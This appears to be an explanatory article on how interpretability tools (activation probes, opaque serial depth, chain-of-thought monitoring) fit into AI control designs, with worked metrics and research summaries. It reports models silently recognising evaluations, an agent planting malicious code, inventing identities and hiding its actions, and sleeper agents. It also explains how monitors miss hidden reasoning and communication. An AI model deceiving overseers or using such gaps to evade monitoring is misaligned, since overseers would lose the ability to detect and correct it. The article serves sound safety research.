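# Using interpretability methods in AI control designs for particular model architectures

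## What a control design needs from a model's internals

AI control is the branch of AI safety that tries to limit the harm an AI system can do even when it does not behave as its developers intended. Much other safety work tries to give a model good aims, while control involves monitoring the model as it runs, whatever its aims, and intervening when something looks wrong. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, uses "control" broadly to mean monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed, "often in a feedback loop". Researchers who work on control usually add the stricter condition that the safeguards should hold even if the model works against them.

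Interpretability, a field related to AI control, studies the computation inside a model. Control designs use it when a safeguard depends on something that the model's text does not show. How they should use it depends on how the model computes, so a design that works for one model can fail on another.

### The four parts of a control design

A control design needs something to observe, a rule that turns the observation into a decision, and an intervention that follows from the decision. For example, if a company lets a coding agent run commands on its servers, the design could observe the command the agent is about to run, the reasoning it wrote beforehand, or the language model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) while it produced both. The rule could be as simple as a suspicion score between 0 and 1 with a cut-off at 0.5. The intervention could be holding the command back,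 calling a human reviewer, or changing the activations so that the model carries on differently.

The remaining part is a test that does not assume a cooperative model. In an ordinary test, testers run the agent on sample tasks and count what goes wrong. The results are weak evidence about a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them. In a control test, testers therefore replace the model with an adversarial copy, which they train or instruct to do damage and get past the safeguards, and they count how often it succeeds.

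These parts depend on each other, because a control design can prevent an attack only if it detects the attack and blocks the command before it runs. The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (2 December 2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it works as intended, from "its actions, outputs, and other available evidence". According to the primer, monitoring prevents harm by triggering automated safeguards or human review. The primer also links the potential harm to how much access an agent has and how high the stakes are in its setting.

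### One token's path through a transformer

To see what can be observed inside a model, suppose the agent's instructions end with the words "clear the old logs on the backup server". Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the last token, "server", the model looks up a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers fixed during training. This vector is the starting value of that position's residual stream, the running vector that every later stage reads from and adds to.

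A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes this vector through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has two steps. The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens. The layer uses the residual stream at "server" to compute three smaller vectors, called the query, key and value. It multiplies the query with the key of every token so far to get matching scores, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average those tokens' values. The layer adds the result to the stream, so the vector at "server" can now hold information about "backup" and "clear". Keys and values don't change once computed, so the software stores them in the key-value cache for later tokens to use.

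After attention comes a block of artificial neurons that works on this one position. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe it, each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. With *h* for the stream, *aᵢ* for how strongly neuron *i* fires and *wᵢ* for its fixed vector, a layer does this:

- *h* ← *h* + attention(*h*, cached keys and values)
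- *h* ← *h* + *a₁w₁* + *a₂w₂* + …

Both steps add to the stream, and much white-box work depends on this. An engineer can copy the stream between any two layers and look for a direction in it that correlates with, say, deception. The engineer can also add a vector there, and the later layers will process it like any other contribution. All these intermediate numbers are called activations.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at "server" into a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and the software picks a token. The software then feeds that token back in as the next input, and the process repeats. Reasoning models produce a long series of tokens, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act.

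Only the chosen token and the cache carry over from one token's computation to the next. The token is readable but holds only about 17 bits of information with a vocabulary of 100,000. The cache is much larger, and people can't read it without tools. A layer can use only what the same layer stored for earlier tokens, so information in the cache never travels back to an earlier layer. A plain transformer that needs more steps in a row than its layers provide therefore has to write out intermediate tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest run of computation that doesn't pass through readable text. Redwood Research, an organisation that works on AI control, wants outside evaluators to verify reports of it for the most capable models.

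### What text shows and what activations show

Black-box monitoring uses only a model's text and actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study, describes its usual form as a second language model that reviews the agent's tool calls and outputs, its chain of thought, or both, alongside conventional security monitoring. White-box monitoring has access to the model's activations. AISI uses the wider term "white box control" for monitoring a model's internal behaviour or intervening in it directly.

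The black-box approach has a good record. *Monitoring Monitorability* built a suite of evaluations to measure monitorability and found that reading the chain of thought works better than watching actions alone, that longer chains are typically easier to monitor, and that leading models are generally but not perfectly monitorable. Watching actions alone is sometimes enough. The forum post *Rogue AI agents* describes an AISI evaluation in which standard security monitoring caught a model that had tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project, invented identities to sway the maintainer, and then tried to hide what it had done.

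Reading a model's text cannot reveal a consideration that affects its behaviour but is never written down. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found such a case before it released Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a tool that turns activations into text descriptions. It surfaced instances where Claude "believed, but did not say" that it was being evaluated, and the team corroborated its audit findings with independent methods. This matters most for the testing part of a control design, because a model's good conduct in a situation it silently treats as a test is weak evidence about its conduct in use.

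White-box monitoring also has blind spots. Activations are lists of numbers, and every tool for reading them extracts only some of their content. A classifier trained to find one kind of deception may miss another. A clean reading therefore doesn't prove that a model isn't deceptive. A contributor to *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, asks whether understanding 99% or even 99.99% of a model would be enough, since the deceptive part might be in the remainder. Monitoring internals can also miss honest mistakes. An agent that deletes the wrong database, believing it is the right one, may show no internal sign of bad intent, while a reviewer who reads the command could stop it. Finally, the method requires access to the model's internals while it runs, which a company that rents a closed model over the internet does not have.

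So activations are an addition to the text record and a poor replacement for it. How much they add is a matter of measurement.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose a monitor gives a suspicion score to nine finished runs of the coding agent. Four runs were harmful, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Five were harmless, with scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The rule flags every run that scores above 0.5.

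Recall is the share of harmful runs that the monitor flags, here three of four, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags, here one of five, or 20%. If the cut-off is lowered to 0.25, the monitor flags all four harmful runs but also two of the harmless ones, so recall rises to 100% and the false positive rate to 40%.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random harmful run scores higher than a random harmless one, so it doesn't depend on a cut-off. Four harmful and five harmless runs make 20 pairs. The harmful runs at 0.9 and 0.8 each score higher than all five harmless runs, the one at 0.6 scores higher than four, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than three. The harmful run scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

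A monitor with a respectable AUROC can still be unusable because harmful runs are rare. If one run in 1,000 is harmful and the cut-off stays at 0.5, then among 100,000 runs the monitor catches 75 of the 100 harmful ones and also flags 19,980 harmless ones. Roughly one alarm in 267 is real, so a control design has to specify who or what will handle the false alarms.

### Why laboratories and institutes want to look inside

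Researchers wanted to use model internals for control before most of the evidence for needing them existed. In March 2025, Neel Nanda, who ran the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, discussed the subject with Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research in a public conversation, *White-box Methods for AI Control* (Nanda, 2025). He loosely defined the field as any control work that uses activations and parameters. He liked chain-of-thought monitoring but expected it to break eventually. Hard tasks push models to reason in text, because a ten-step plan is easier to carry out one written step at a time than in a single pass through the layers. But a capable model could work out that people read the text, and an architecture that reasoned in vectors would remove the pressure to write. Nanda also warned against choosing white-box methods because they feel safer, since any greater robustness should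 show up in tests.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Redwood Research and other organisations, recommended investing in monitoring models' written reasoning and warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that leading models had little ability to shape their written reasoning on demand, which makes it harder for them to hide things from a reader.

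By November, there were signs that models' reasoning was becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracked two proxies for monitorability, which were how well a model reasons without written steps and how far it can control the steps it writes. Better text prediction and some architecture changes improved reasoning without written steps, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over written ones. OpenAI rightly calls both measures imperfect, since a model that can reason silently won't necessarily use that ability to deceive anyone. Still, both changed in ways that weaken a text monitor. Taylor and colleagues, who track properties that help monitoring in AISI's tests of unreleased models, also report that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

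Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from a long-term effort to understand networks fully to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December. One reason is that models now do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes that improving, evaluating and deploying white-box monitoring has become more urgent.

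Another of Lindsey's reasons is that AI systems have already attacked real people's systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. A control design should therefore store evidence about the model's internals as well as raise live alarms. AISI's primer cautions that many monitoring techniques are new, that researchers poorly understand their limits, and that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops.

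### Why the architecture matters

For control, "architecture" has to cover the whole computation a model performs when it runs, including loops, memory and how its outputs are fed back in as inputs. Engineers often use the word more narrowly, for the arrangement of a model's layers.

A control design depends on where the model's reasoning appears. An ordinary reasoning model might write 400 tokens of planning before it runs a command, and a second model can review them. A latent-reasoning model can plan by feeding a vector back in as its next input, without writing a token, so the same reviewer would receive only the command. A classifier trained on activations at written tokens has a similar problem, because these planning steps produce no written tokens. Its designers have to find the positions where planning now happens, collect examples there and measure recall again.

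Where an edit takes effect depends on the model's architecture. If an engineer adds a vector to the residual stream after layer 20 of an ordinary 40-layer transformer, at the token "server", the addition affects layers 21 to 40 at that position. It can also reach later tokens through the keys and values those layers cache, but it doesn't change the cached entries for earlier tokens. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times for each token. If the block runs four times, code attached to one of its layers adds the vector four times, and each later pass works on a stream that already contains the earlier additions. A strength that slightly steers the ordinary model may therefore ruin the looped model's output. Applying the edit only on the final pass avoids the repetition, but by then the model may have done most of the reasoning that the edit was meant to change.

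## Measuring how much a model can compute without writing it down

To fit a control design to an architecture, designers first have to measure how much reasoning the model can do before it has to write down an intermediate result. If it can do only a little, it has to write out any plan with many dependent steps, and a second model can review that text. A model that can work through the whole plan in its activations doesn't have to write it out, so the design needs tools that read those activations.

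In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind proposed opaque serial depth as a measure of how much a model can compute without writing it down. They wanted to make precise the argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a transformer has to write out some of its reasoning when a task takes enough consecutive steps.

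### Counting steps that have to wait for each other

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use circuit depth to measure how much a model can compute without writing it down. Circuit depth comes from computational complexity theory, the mathematical study of how hard problems are to compute, and using it avoids having to decide what counts as a layer. The number of layers would be the simplest measure, but normalisation, for example, which rescales a vector between other operations, could be a layer of its own or part of the next one.

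A circuit breaks a computation down into gates, which are simple operations connected by wires. A gate either combines two numbers with an associative operation, such as addition, multiplication or taking the maximum, or applies a piecewise analytic function (roughly, one made of smooth pieces) to a single number. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. Gates that run in parallel count as one step, so depth measures how many steps must happen one after another.

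Adding up 4,096 numbers, for example, takes 4,095 additions but a depth of only 12. The circuit adds the numbers in pairs, then adds the 2,048 results in pairs, and so on until one number is left. In general, a sum of *n* numbers has depth log₂ *n*, rounded up.

Many circuits can compute the same function, and the depth of a neural network *f* is the depth of the shallowest one:

- Depth(*f*) = the minimum, over all permitted circuits *C* that compute *f*, of the longest path in *C*

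The circuit's size must be at most polynomial in the network's number of parameters. Without that limit, a lookup table with an answer for every possible input would qualify, and a deep computation could look shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is probably intractable, but any permitted circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, and an engineer can get one from the network's code. The depths below are all upper bounds of this kind.

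Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and applies the ReLU (1 step). The four neurons work at the same time, so the layer has depth 2.
- In the second hidden layer, each neuron multiplies four inputs by weights (1 step), adds up the four products in pairs (2 steps) and applies the ReLU (1 step), which makes 4.
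- The output multiplies four inputs by weights (1 step) and adds up the products (2 steps), which makes 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Doubling both hidden layers to eight neurons would lengthen each of the two sums by one step and raise the total to 11. Adding a third hidden layer of four neurons instead would raise it to 13. Extra layers increase this measure more than extra width does.

### Marking the readable points

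Each token a model produces becomes an input to its next pass, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the whole run as one large circuit. They then mark the nodes that people can read, which always include the prompt and the final answer.

The algorithm runs a depth-first search backwards along the wires from each readable node, ending a branch when it reaches another readable node. It calculates the total depth at each operation by adding the operation's own depth to the largest total among the operations that feed into it. The largest result across all readable nodes is the opaque serial depth.

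If a coding agent writes 400 readable tokens of planning before it runs a command, no unreadable path is longer than one pass through the layers, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of a single pass. If the same agent planned in 400 unreadable vectors, the longest unreadable path would run through all 400 passes. For a control design, it matters where the path runs as well as how long it is, because a monitor that reads activations has to read them somewhere along that path.

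Deciding which nodes are readable takes judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether a monitor can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the node alone, and searching for questions it can't answer. They also consider what training optimised the node for. Training to imitate human writing gives tokens roughly their ordinary meanings, while rewards for solving hard problems may change those meanings. When a model has had both kinds of training, an engineer can replace its reasoning with a paraphrase and see whether performance drops. A drop suggests that the model was using something other than the ordinary meaning of the words, although unfamiliar phrasing alone can also lower performance.

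### The depth of ordinary transformers

Brown-Cohen and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google, and counted all tokens as readable. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, has 26 layers. Of these, 22 attend to only the latest 512 tokens and have depth 169 each. The other four attend to the whole context of up to 32,768 tokens and have depth 181 each. Looking up the input token, normalising the last vector and computing the output add 48. The total depth is therefore 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490.

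| Model | Layers | Depth with *T* tokens of context | Depth at full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T* | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ *T* | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ *T* | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the context length adds only 8 steps to the smallest model and 20 to the largest.

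For transformers in general, the bound is O(*L*(log *T* + log *D*)), ignoring constant factors, where *L* is the number of layers, *T* the number of tokens and *D* the length of the residual stream vectors. Each layer sums over the entries of a vector, which takes log *D* steps, and over earlier tokens, which takes log *T* steps. The layers run one after another. Because logarithms grow slowly, a plain transformer can become much deeper only by gaining layers.

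The bound on depth is different for other architectures. A model that reasons in *K* unreadable vectors before it answers has depth O(*LK*(log *T* + log *D*)). Recurrent layers add a term proportional to *T*. If unreadable memory persists between queries, depth can't be bounded in terms of *L*, *T* and *D*.

Complexity theory gives some reason to think that low depth restricts what a model can plan without writing it down. Under widely believed conjectures, some problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time have no shallow circuits. One of them is planning in a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choices with partly random outcomes. But these results describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so a designer can't use them to determine whether a particular attack would fit into Gemma's 4,490 steps.

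Calculating a depth by hand can take hours, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that does it in seconds. It needs only the architecture's code, not a trained model. For the Gemma 3 models, its bounds are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand.

A mixture-of-experts layer has many separate blocks of neurons, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. The experts work side by side, so adding more of them gives the model more parameters without lengthening its longest path. The program calculated a depth of 4,096 for a test mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion parameters, about 11 billion of them active for any one token. It calculated 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, a dense model, in which every token goes through all the neurons.

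That comparison exaggerates the effect of the experts. The mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers and a context of 512 tokens, while the Gemma model had 48 layers and its full context. By the formula in the table, shortening Gemma's context to 512 tokens would lower its depth by only about 1.5%, but cutting Gemma to 28 layers would lower the program's figure to about 6,600, roughly two thirds of the way to 4,096. Narrower vectors and other design differences may explain some of the rest. It is safer to conclude that experts let developers add parameters without adding layers, so a mixture-of-experts model tends to be shallower than a dense model of the same total size.

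### A definition that companies could apply before training

Judgements about readability are a problem if companies are to report depths and outsiders are to compare them. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, published in November by Redwood Research, replace the open judgement with fixed conditions. An engineer can check them before training starts, from the architecture, the training recipe and the planned way of running the model. A node that meets the conditions is "natural-language-rooted":

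- Pre-training has taught the model to produce human-understandable material at that node. This can be code, images or audio as well as prose, and it can include reasoning copied from another model.
- The node outputs only tokens that got their meanings from that training, apart from a few with fixed meanings, such as the marker for the end of a text.
- Nobody has changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a different type of data.

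The last condition closes a loophole involving natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic used to turn Claude's activations into text descriptions. These autoencoders also have a part that turns the text back into activations. A developer could put one between the passes of a latent-reasoning model, so that every step went through a block of text. If the text preserved the activations almost perfectly, it would be a code for them, regardless of what its words seemed to mean.

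Sheffield and colleagues also rule out backpropagation through the tokens. Backpropagation works out how to change each part of a network to improve its result. If it runs from a later pass back through a token into an earlier pass, it can shape the token into whatever helps the later pass, with nothing to keep the token close to its human meaning. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't do this, because the software picks one definite token at each step and backpropagation stops there.

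These conditions are stricter than the earlier ones about what the model feeds back to itself, and looser about reinforcement learning. Some methods feed back a weighted mixture of several tokens' vectors instead of a single token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still count the mixture as readable, since it consists of ordinary tokens and training hasn't changed. Sheffield and colleagues don't, because the model never saw such mixtures in pre-training. A run with 1,000 of these steps therefore has the depth of one pass under the earlier definition and 1,000 passes under the newer one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would also trust a chain of thought less after very heavy reinforcement learning, whereas the amount of reinforcement learning makes no difference under the newer definition.

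The newer version also uses more powerful gates. Each one can compute any function that turns two 32-bit values into one, and a circuit may have up to 10²⁶ of them. For example, one gate can multiply two activations by fixed weights, add the products and apply a ReLU. Gemma 3 1B has a depth of 1,954 on this scale and 4,490 on the older one, so figures from the two scales can't be compared directly.

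For a standard transformer with *L* layers, vectors of length *d* and a context of *S* tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximation:

- depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17), with each logarithm rounded up

Most of these steps come from long sums. In each layer, three sums run over *d* numbers and take log₂ *d* steps each: one to compute the queries, keys and values, one to combine the results of attention, and one to feed the block of neurons. A fourth sum runs over the neurons, usually about 4*d* of them, and takes log₂ *d* + 2 steps. Matching a query with a key takes 7 steps if those vectors have 128 entries, and the weighted average over earlier tokens takes log₂ *S*. The remaining operations take another 8 steps, so the constant is 2 + 7 + 8 = 17. The formula assumes that every layer attends to the whole context, which isn't true of many current models.

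Consider a model with 48 layers, vectors of length *d* = 4,096 and a context of *S* = 131,072 tokens. Log₂ *d* is 12 and log₂ *S* is 17, so each layer has depth 48 + 17 + 17 = 82, and the model has depth 48 × 82 = 3,936. If an engineer turns it into a looped transformer that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token, with no readable step in between, the number of parameters stays the same but the depth rises to 4 × 3,936 = 15,744.

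Sheffield and colleagues say that no open-weight chain-of-thought model has a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. The looped model would be just within the existing range, so a fixed limit of 17,000 would allow it, even though it can do four times as much serial computation per token as the model it came from. It is as deep as a 192-layer transformer of the same width. *Computational depth is all you need* (Vegesna and Dahal, 2026) reports that leading models have around 100 layers, about as many as GPT-3 had in 2020.

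Sheffield and colleagues estimate that depth would grow by a factor of about 1.22 a year if developers kept scaling ordinary transformers as they have so far. At that rate, depth would take about seven years to quadruple. Latent reasoning would increase depth far more, since 1,000 unreadable steps with the 48-layer model would have a depth of about 3.9 million.

### What the number leaves out

Depth limits how much a model can compute in one unreadable stretch, but a model may use much less than its full depth. Vegesna and Dahal note that many transformer layers typically contribute very little to the prediction. They estimate the depth a model uses by decoding the residual stream after each layer and finding the layer after which the prediction stays close to the final one. They aim to increase this depth, and report that deeper computation makes training 1.6 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations.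 They project a factor of 3.1 at 10²⁶. If that holds, developers will have a commercial reason to build deeper models regardless of the effect on monitoring.

Silent reasoning can also improve while depth stays the same. The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models do more without written reasoning when their base models have lower perplexity, meaning they predict text better. This fits with what OpenAI found across the stages of building a model. More or better training data can lower perplexity without adding layers. GPT-6 Astra is also substantially harder to monitor than earlier OpenAI models, although OpenAI puts its depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so depth gave little warning of the change.

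A low depth doesn't guarantee legible text either. A model's depth on Sheffield and colleagues' definition stays the same even if reinforcement learning gradually turns its written reasoning into gibberish. They deliberately left legibility out of the definition because nobody can know before training how legible the reasoning will be, and because companies might respond to a rule requiring clean English by training the chain of thought to look clean, which could make it a less accurate record of the model's reasoning. A designer who relies on a text monitor therefore has to measure the monitor's recall on the finished model, even if the model is shallow.

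The result also depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma writes many tokens in parallel and revises them over several steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if people can read the states between steps, and at up to roughly 48 times if they can't. Anyone who quotes a depth should therefore say which nodes they counted as readable.

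Some operations add depth without adding any real ability to reason. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, runs a series of rescalings on a small table of numbers twice in each of its 61 layers. Each series adds about 100 to the depth, for a total of 12,200. But each rescaling takes in only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model learned, so it can't hold a plan. Sheffield and colleagues call the high figure a flaw in their definition, and without these operations the longest remaining path is 25% shorter. They treat Kimi-K3 differently because its extra depth comes from recurrent layers that could do some useful computation.

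Depth can also miss hidden communication. Two deep latent-reasoning models can have about the same depth whether they exchange English messages or activations, but an overseer can read only the English. Sheffield and colleagues suggest also reporting the total computation in any group of models connected without readable text. This total would rise sharply if a company linked many agents through their activations.

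Low depth is a reason for a control design to trust text monitors to catch some attacks but not others. Setting up an unauthorised copy of a model inside a company probably takes a lot of planning, and a shallow model would have to do much of it in writing. Recognising a test probably takes little serial reasoning, which may be why Claude Opus 4.6 could treat a situation as an evaluation without writing that down. Even a shallow model therefore needs some activation monitoring to catch short, consequential judgements. A deep model may also make long plans in its activations.

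### Redwood's reporting proposal

Outsiders can't calculate any of this for a closed model unless its developer discloses something about the architecture. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (September 2026) sets out what companies should disclose. It covers all general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes used only internally. If companies reported only on released products, the public would learn about an architecture after the developer had committed to it.

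Redwood wants companies to publish the rough distribution of opaque serial depth across these models and to have an outside evaluator verify it. The evaluator might not need to see the architecture, since interviews with employees and a way for staff to report false statements to the evaluator could be enough. Companies should also publish their method and apply it to open-weight models, and it may be best to give each result as a multiple of an open model's depth. This would make it harder to get a flattering number by searching for a shallower circuit, since the same search would lower the open model's depth too. Companies could also, or instead, show whether a new method raises a model's ability without written reasoning by more than its overall ability would predict.

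Under the proposal, companies should report depth and also share evidence, perhaps every six months, about how well people can monitor their models. They should let outside experts see the unredacted results and run their own experiments. Redwood sketches a test in which a model has to complete an ordinary task and secretly carry out a harmful one while a monitor reads its chain of thought. Testers could begin by telling the model to avoid detection, then search for a better prompt, and then fine-tune the model to do the harmful task covertly. Fine-tuning matters because a model might otherwise hold back its ability to evade the monitor.

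Finally, each company would publish a policy on architectures that allow much more hidden reasoning. The policy would explain how the company identifies them, what test results would show that such an architecture is still monitorable, and how the company weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood would also like to know roughly how much research computing power and how many researchers each company devotes to these architectures.

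Redwood concedes that this reporting would reveal some intellectual property, so it allows redactions, but it argues that the public interest outweighs the loss. It also accepts that one group of tests, in which auditors try to explain the misbehaviour of specially trained models, would take much more work than the others. Redwood admits that depth is an incomplete check on communication between agents, because agents that share parts of their key-value caches might pass each other hidden information with little increase in depth. Companies would have to describe those channels separately. The weakest part of the plan is verification by interview, since an employee can honestly report a depth that someone else calculated wrongly. An evaluator who could run the published method on the model's actual code would catch such an error, but the company would then have to show the evaluator the architecture.

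## Probes that classify a model's activations

Even a shallow model can make a short, consequential judgement without writing it down. The simplest tool for detecting such a judgement is a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations and estimates whether one chosen property is present, such as "this request asks for help with a cyberattack". The model computes the activations anyway, so running a probe on them takes very little extra compute.

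### Building a probe

The designer starts by choosing a property and collecting examples with and without it. For the coding agent with access to a company's servers, the property could be "the user wants help with an attack" or "the agent is about to break a rule it knows about". A security expert can label the first property by reading user requests. The second is harder to label, because a forbidden command looks the same whether the agent knowingly broke the rule or overlooked it.

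Researchers often get around this by writing the examples themselves. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), a team at Anthropic did so for sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears and then do harm. The team wrote an exchange in which a user asks whether the assistant is doing something dangerous, recorded the activations once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and subtracted one from the other. The resulting direction almost perfectly separated coding questions that the model would answer with insecure code from those it would answer normally.

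Later probes used more varied examples. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on contrasting pairs and role-played deception, then tested them on more realistic cases such as simulated insider trading. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on synthetic data to recognise conversations that might lead to significant harm. These probes reached a mean AUROC above 0.91 on real-world data that differed from the training set.

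Real cases of misconduct may be too rare to fill a training set. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes for spam and dishonesty with one to ten positive examples. Using all the available negative examples, instead of an equal number, raised AUROC by about 0.05 on average for the best probes. With 50 or more positives, the gain almost disappeared. Adding positives written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but performance fell when they multiplied the examples by ten or twenty, perhaps because the probes began to learn the generator's style. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, so subtle misconduct may need many more examples.

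Labels for dishonesty also have to separate lying from ignorance. Tyagi and Heimersheim used a benchmark that pairs a neutral question, such as when the Eiffel Tower was completed, with a later prompt that pressures the model to give a false answer. They kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly without pressure.

Next, the designer runs every example through the model and saves the residual stream after a chosen layer, at one or more tokens. A linear probe turns each saved vector into a probability:

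- *p* = sigmoid(*w* · *h* + *b*), where sigmoid(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

Here *h* is the vector of activations, *w* is a weight vector of the same length, and *b* is a single number. The product *w* · *h* multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Suppose the model's vectors had only three entries and training produced *w* = (1.2, −0.8, 0.4) and *b* = −1.5. For a request with activations *h* = (2, −1, 0.5), the score is 2.4 + 0.8 + 0.2 − 1.5 = 1.9, and the sigmoid turns this into *p* = 0.87. For a request with *h* = (0.5, 1, 1), the score is 0.6 − 0.8 + 0.4 − 1.5 = −1.3, which gives *p* = 0.21.

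Logistic regression, the usual way of fitting a linear probe, adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for the positive examples and close to 0 for the negative ones. A simpler method, difference in means, averages the vectors in each class and uses the difference between the two averages as *w*.

The designer should choose the probe's cut-off separately, using examples that the probe hasn't trained on. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues allowed their probe to flag at most 1% of neutral chats and then measured how many deceptive responses it caught. The acceptable false positive rate depends on what the system does when the probe flags something.

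### Combining the tokens of a long input

A model computes a separate vector for every token, but a monitor usually needs one decision for the whole input. The simplest option is to use only the last token, because attention may have carried the relevant information there. Otherwise the probe can compute a score *zⱼ* = *w* · *hⱼ* + *b* for each token *j* and combine the scores:

- Mean: add up the scores and divide by the number of tokens *n*.
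- Maximum: take the highest score.
- Moving average: update *mⱼ* = *α zⱼ* + (1 − *α*) *mⱼ*₋₁ at each token and take the highest *mⱼ*.
- Rolling window: average every run of, say, ten consecutive tokens and take the highest average.
- Learned attention: take the weighted average *a*₁*z*₁ + … + *aₙzₙ*, where *aⱼ* is proportional to exp(*q* · *hⱼ*) and the weights add up to 1. The vector *q* is learned along with the rest of the probe.

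These methods differ most when a long input contains one harmful passage. Suppose each harmless token scores −2 and the harmful passage has ten tokens that score +4 each. Let *α* be 0.5, and let the attention probe give a harmful token 20 times the weight of a harmless one. The last column replaces the passage with one harmless token that happens to score +4 and gets the same extra weight.

| Method | 20 tokens, 10 harmful | 1,000 tokens, 10 harmful | 1,000 tokens, one stray +4 |
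|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | −1.94 | −1.99 |
| Maximum | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Moving average | 3.99 | 3.99 | 1.00 |
| Rolling window | 4.00 | 4.00 | −1.40 |
| Learned attention | 3.71 | −0.99 | −1.88 |

With a cut-off at zero, the mean detects the passage in the short input but misses it in the long one, because 990 harmless tokens dilute it. Learned attention works on longer inputs but has the same weakness. In an input of 900,000 tokens, its score would fall back to almost exactly −2.

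Taking the maximum score finds the passage in an input of any length but produces more false alarms as inputs get longer. If one harmless token in 100,000 scored above the cut-off by chance, the probe would flag about 1% of harmless inputs with 1,000 tokens and nearly all of those with 900,000. The moving average and the rolling window give fewer false alarms because they require several high scores close together, although the moving average would need a cut-off above 1 to ignore the stray token in the table.

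A pooling method that works well for detecting a short harmful passage may work poorly for other properties. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared pooling methods for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. Taking the maximum did worse than using the last token in all six cases, lowering AUROC by up to 0.10 on truthfulness. Averaging did slightly better than the last token for sentiment, perhaps because a review expresses its sentiment throughout, but the difference was not significant.

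### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Dilution was a serious problem when Google DeepMind developed probes for its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues set out to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because security professionals ask similar questions for legitimate reasons, such as how attackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach.

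The team trained the probes on activations from the model's middle layer, using about 3,200 examples, most of them short attack prompts or ordinary user requests. They trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. To set the cut-off, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. They gave much less weight to a false alarm on a legitimate security question.

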